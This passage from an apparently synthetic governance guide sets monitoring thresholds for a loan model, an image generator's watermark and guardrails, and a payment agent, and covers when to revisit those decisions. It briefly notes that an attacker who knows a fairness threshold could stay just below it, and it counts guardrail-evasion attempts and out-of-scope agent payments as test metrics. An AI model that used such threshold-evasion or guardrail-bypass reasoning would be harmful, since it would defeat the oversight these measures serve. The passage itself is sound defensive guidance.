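The bank rejects detectability because Article 50 does not cover credit scores and nobody would gain by hiding where a score came from. The bank would adopt detectability if it added a tool that wrote letters to applicants, since the letters would be generated text.

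Each adopted property needs a measure, a threshold and an owner. The thresholds below are examples, and each team would have to set its own.

| System and property | Measure | Threshold | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan model: fairness | Equalised odds difference on each new batch of 10,000 past applications | Investigate above 8 points | Head of credit risk |
| Loan model: auditability | Staged incidents that an examiner explains correctly from the records | At least 18 of 20 | Head of internal audit |
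| Public generator: detectability | Marked pictures that the detector recognises after cropping and compression | At least 95%, with at most one false alarm per 100,000 unmarked pictures | Head of product |
| Public generator: robustness of guardrails | Testers' attempts that produce a banned picture | None in 3,000 | Head of security |
| Payment agent: authorisation integrity | Test runs, with attacks, that include a payment outside the written limits | None in 300 | Finance director |
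| Payment agent: accountability | Payments on the bank statement that the firm can trace to one authorised person | All of them, checked daily | Financial controller |

### Where the thresholds come from

The bank's threshold must be far enough above the normal value to avoid constant false alarms. In the earlier example, the normal equalised odds difference was 2.5 points, and each batch had 6,000 qualified applicants in group A and 600 in group B. With groups of that size, the gap between their approval rates varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 1.7 points. A threshold of 8 points is 5.5 points above normal, or about 3.2 standard deviations, so chance alone would trigger an investigation roughly once in 1,500 batches.

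The earlier attack raised the difference to 22.5 points, which the bank would notice at once. But an attacker who knew the limit could add up to 5.5 points without crossing it, causing about 33 more qualified people in group B to be refused in every batch. A lower limit would protect more of them but cause more false alarms. The bank can also see whether approved applicants repaid but not whether refused ones would have, so it may have to estimate the missing outcomes or approve a small random sample of borderline applicants.

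For the generator, establishing a low false-alarm rate takes much more testing than estimating the detection rate. A thousand marked pictures are enough for a fairly good estimate of the share the detector recognises. To claim at most one false alarm in 100,000 at 95% confidence, the developer would need to test about 300,000 unmarked pictures without a single false alarm. If it cannot test that many, it should claim a higher false-alarm rate.

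The guardrail test has a similar limit. If 3,000 attempts all fail, the true success rate is probably below 0.1%. If the developer blocks each account after ten attempts, and attempts are independent, an account would then have at most about a 1% chance of success. If 10,000 people each made ten attempts, as many as 100 could still get a banned picture. The developer therefore also needs a way for people to report such pictures and a quick way to block the prompts that produced them.

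The firm with the payment agent can work backwards from the loss it is prepared to accept. If it expects n attacks a year, each of which could cost c, and can tolerate an expected annual loss of L, then the success rate should be no higher than

r = L / (n × c).

If a firm faces 50 attacks a year, could lose £5,000 from each and can tolerate a loss of £2,500 a year, r is 1%. If none of 300 test runs goes out of scope, the firm can be 95% confident that the true rate on such tests is below 1%.

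The formula assumes that attackers do not learn. A supplier who finds a way to avoid the limit would use it on every invoice, so the number of attacks and their success rate would both rise. The test result is a reason to let the agent start work, but a daily cap on total payments to any one supplier would limit the loss if the result were misleading.

Accountability for payments can have a stricter threshold because the firm can count every payment. If the bank statement shows 1,000 payments and the firm can trace only 999, somebody should investigate the remaining one that day. A 99% threshold would let a thief hide up to ten payments in every thousand.

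### When to decide again

A decision to adopt or reject a property depends on facts that change. The team should write down those facts and reopen the decision when one of the following happens.

- **A legal duty starts or expands.** For the bank, the main date is 2 December 2027. If its model is exempt because it was already in use, a significant change to the design would end the exemption.
- **The system gets a new power or purpose.** Examples are a drafting agent that gains access to the bank account, and a scoring model that starts to write letters. The Act treats an unplanned change as a "substantial modification" if it affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which someone assessed the system.
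- **The company's role changes.** A firm that starts selling another company's system under its own name may become its provider and take on the provider's duties.
- **Somebody gets past a control.** This includes attacks on similar systems elsewhere. For the banned sexual images, the recitals call for adequate corrective measures when someone observes or reports a way around the safeguards.
- **A measure crosses its threshold, or stops working.** A generator's owner might lose access to the watermark detector, for example, or the bank might have too few applicants in one group to calculate a useful gap.
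- **A better measure or standard appears.** This could turn a goal such as human autonomy into a property that a team can test.
- **The owner leaves.** The property has no owner until somebody else accepts the job and has the authority to stop the system.

The team should also schedule a review in case it misses these events. A routine software update may give an agent a new tool, and a successful attack may go undetected. A yearly review may be enough for the loan model if its design is stable. The payment agent probably needs one every few months, and also before its spending limit is raised.
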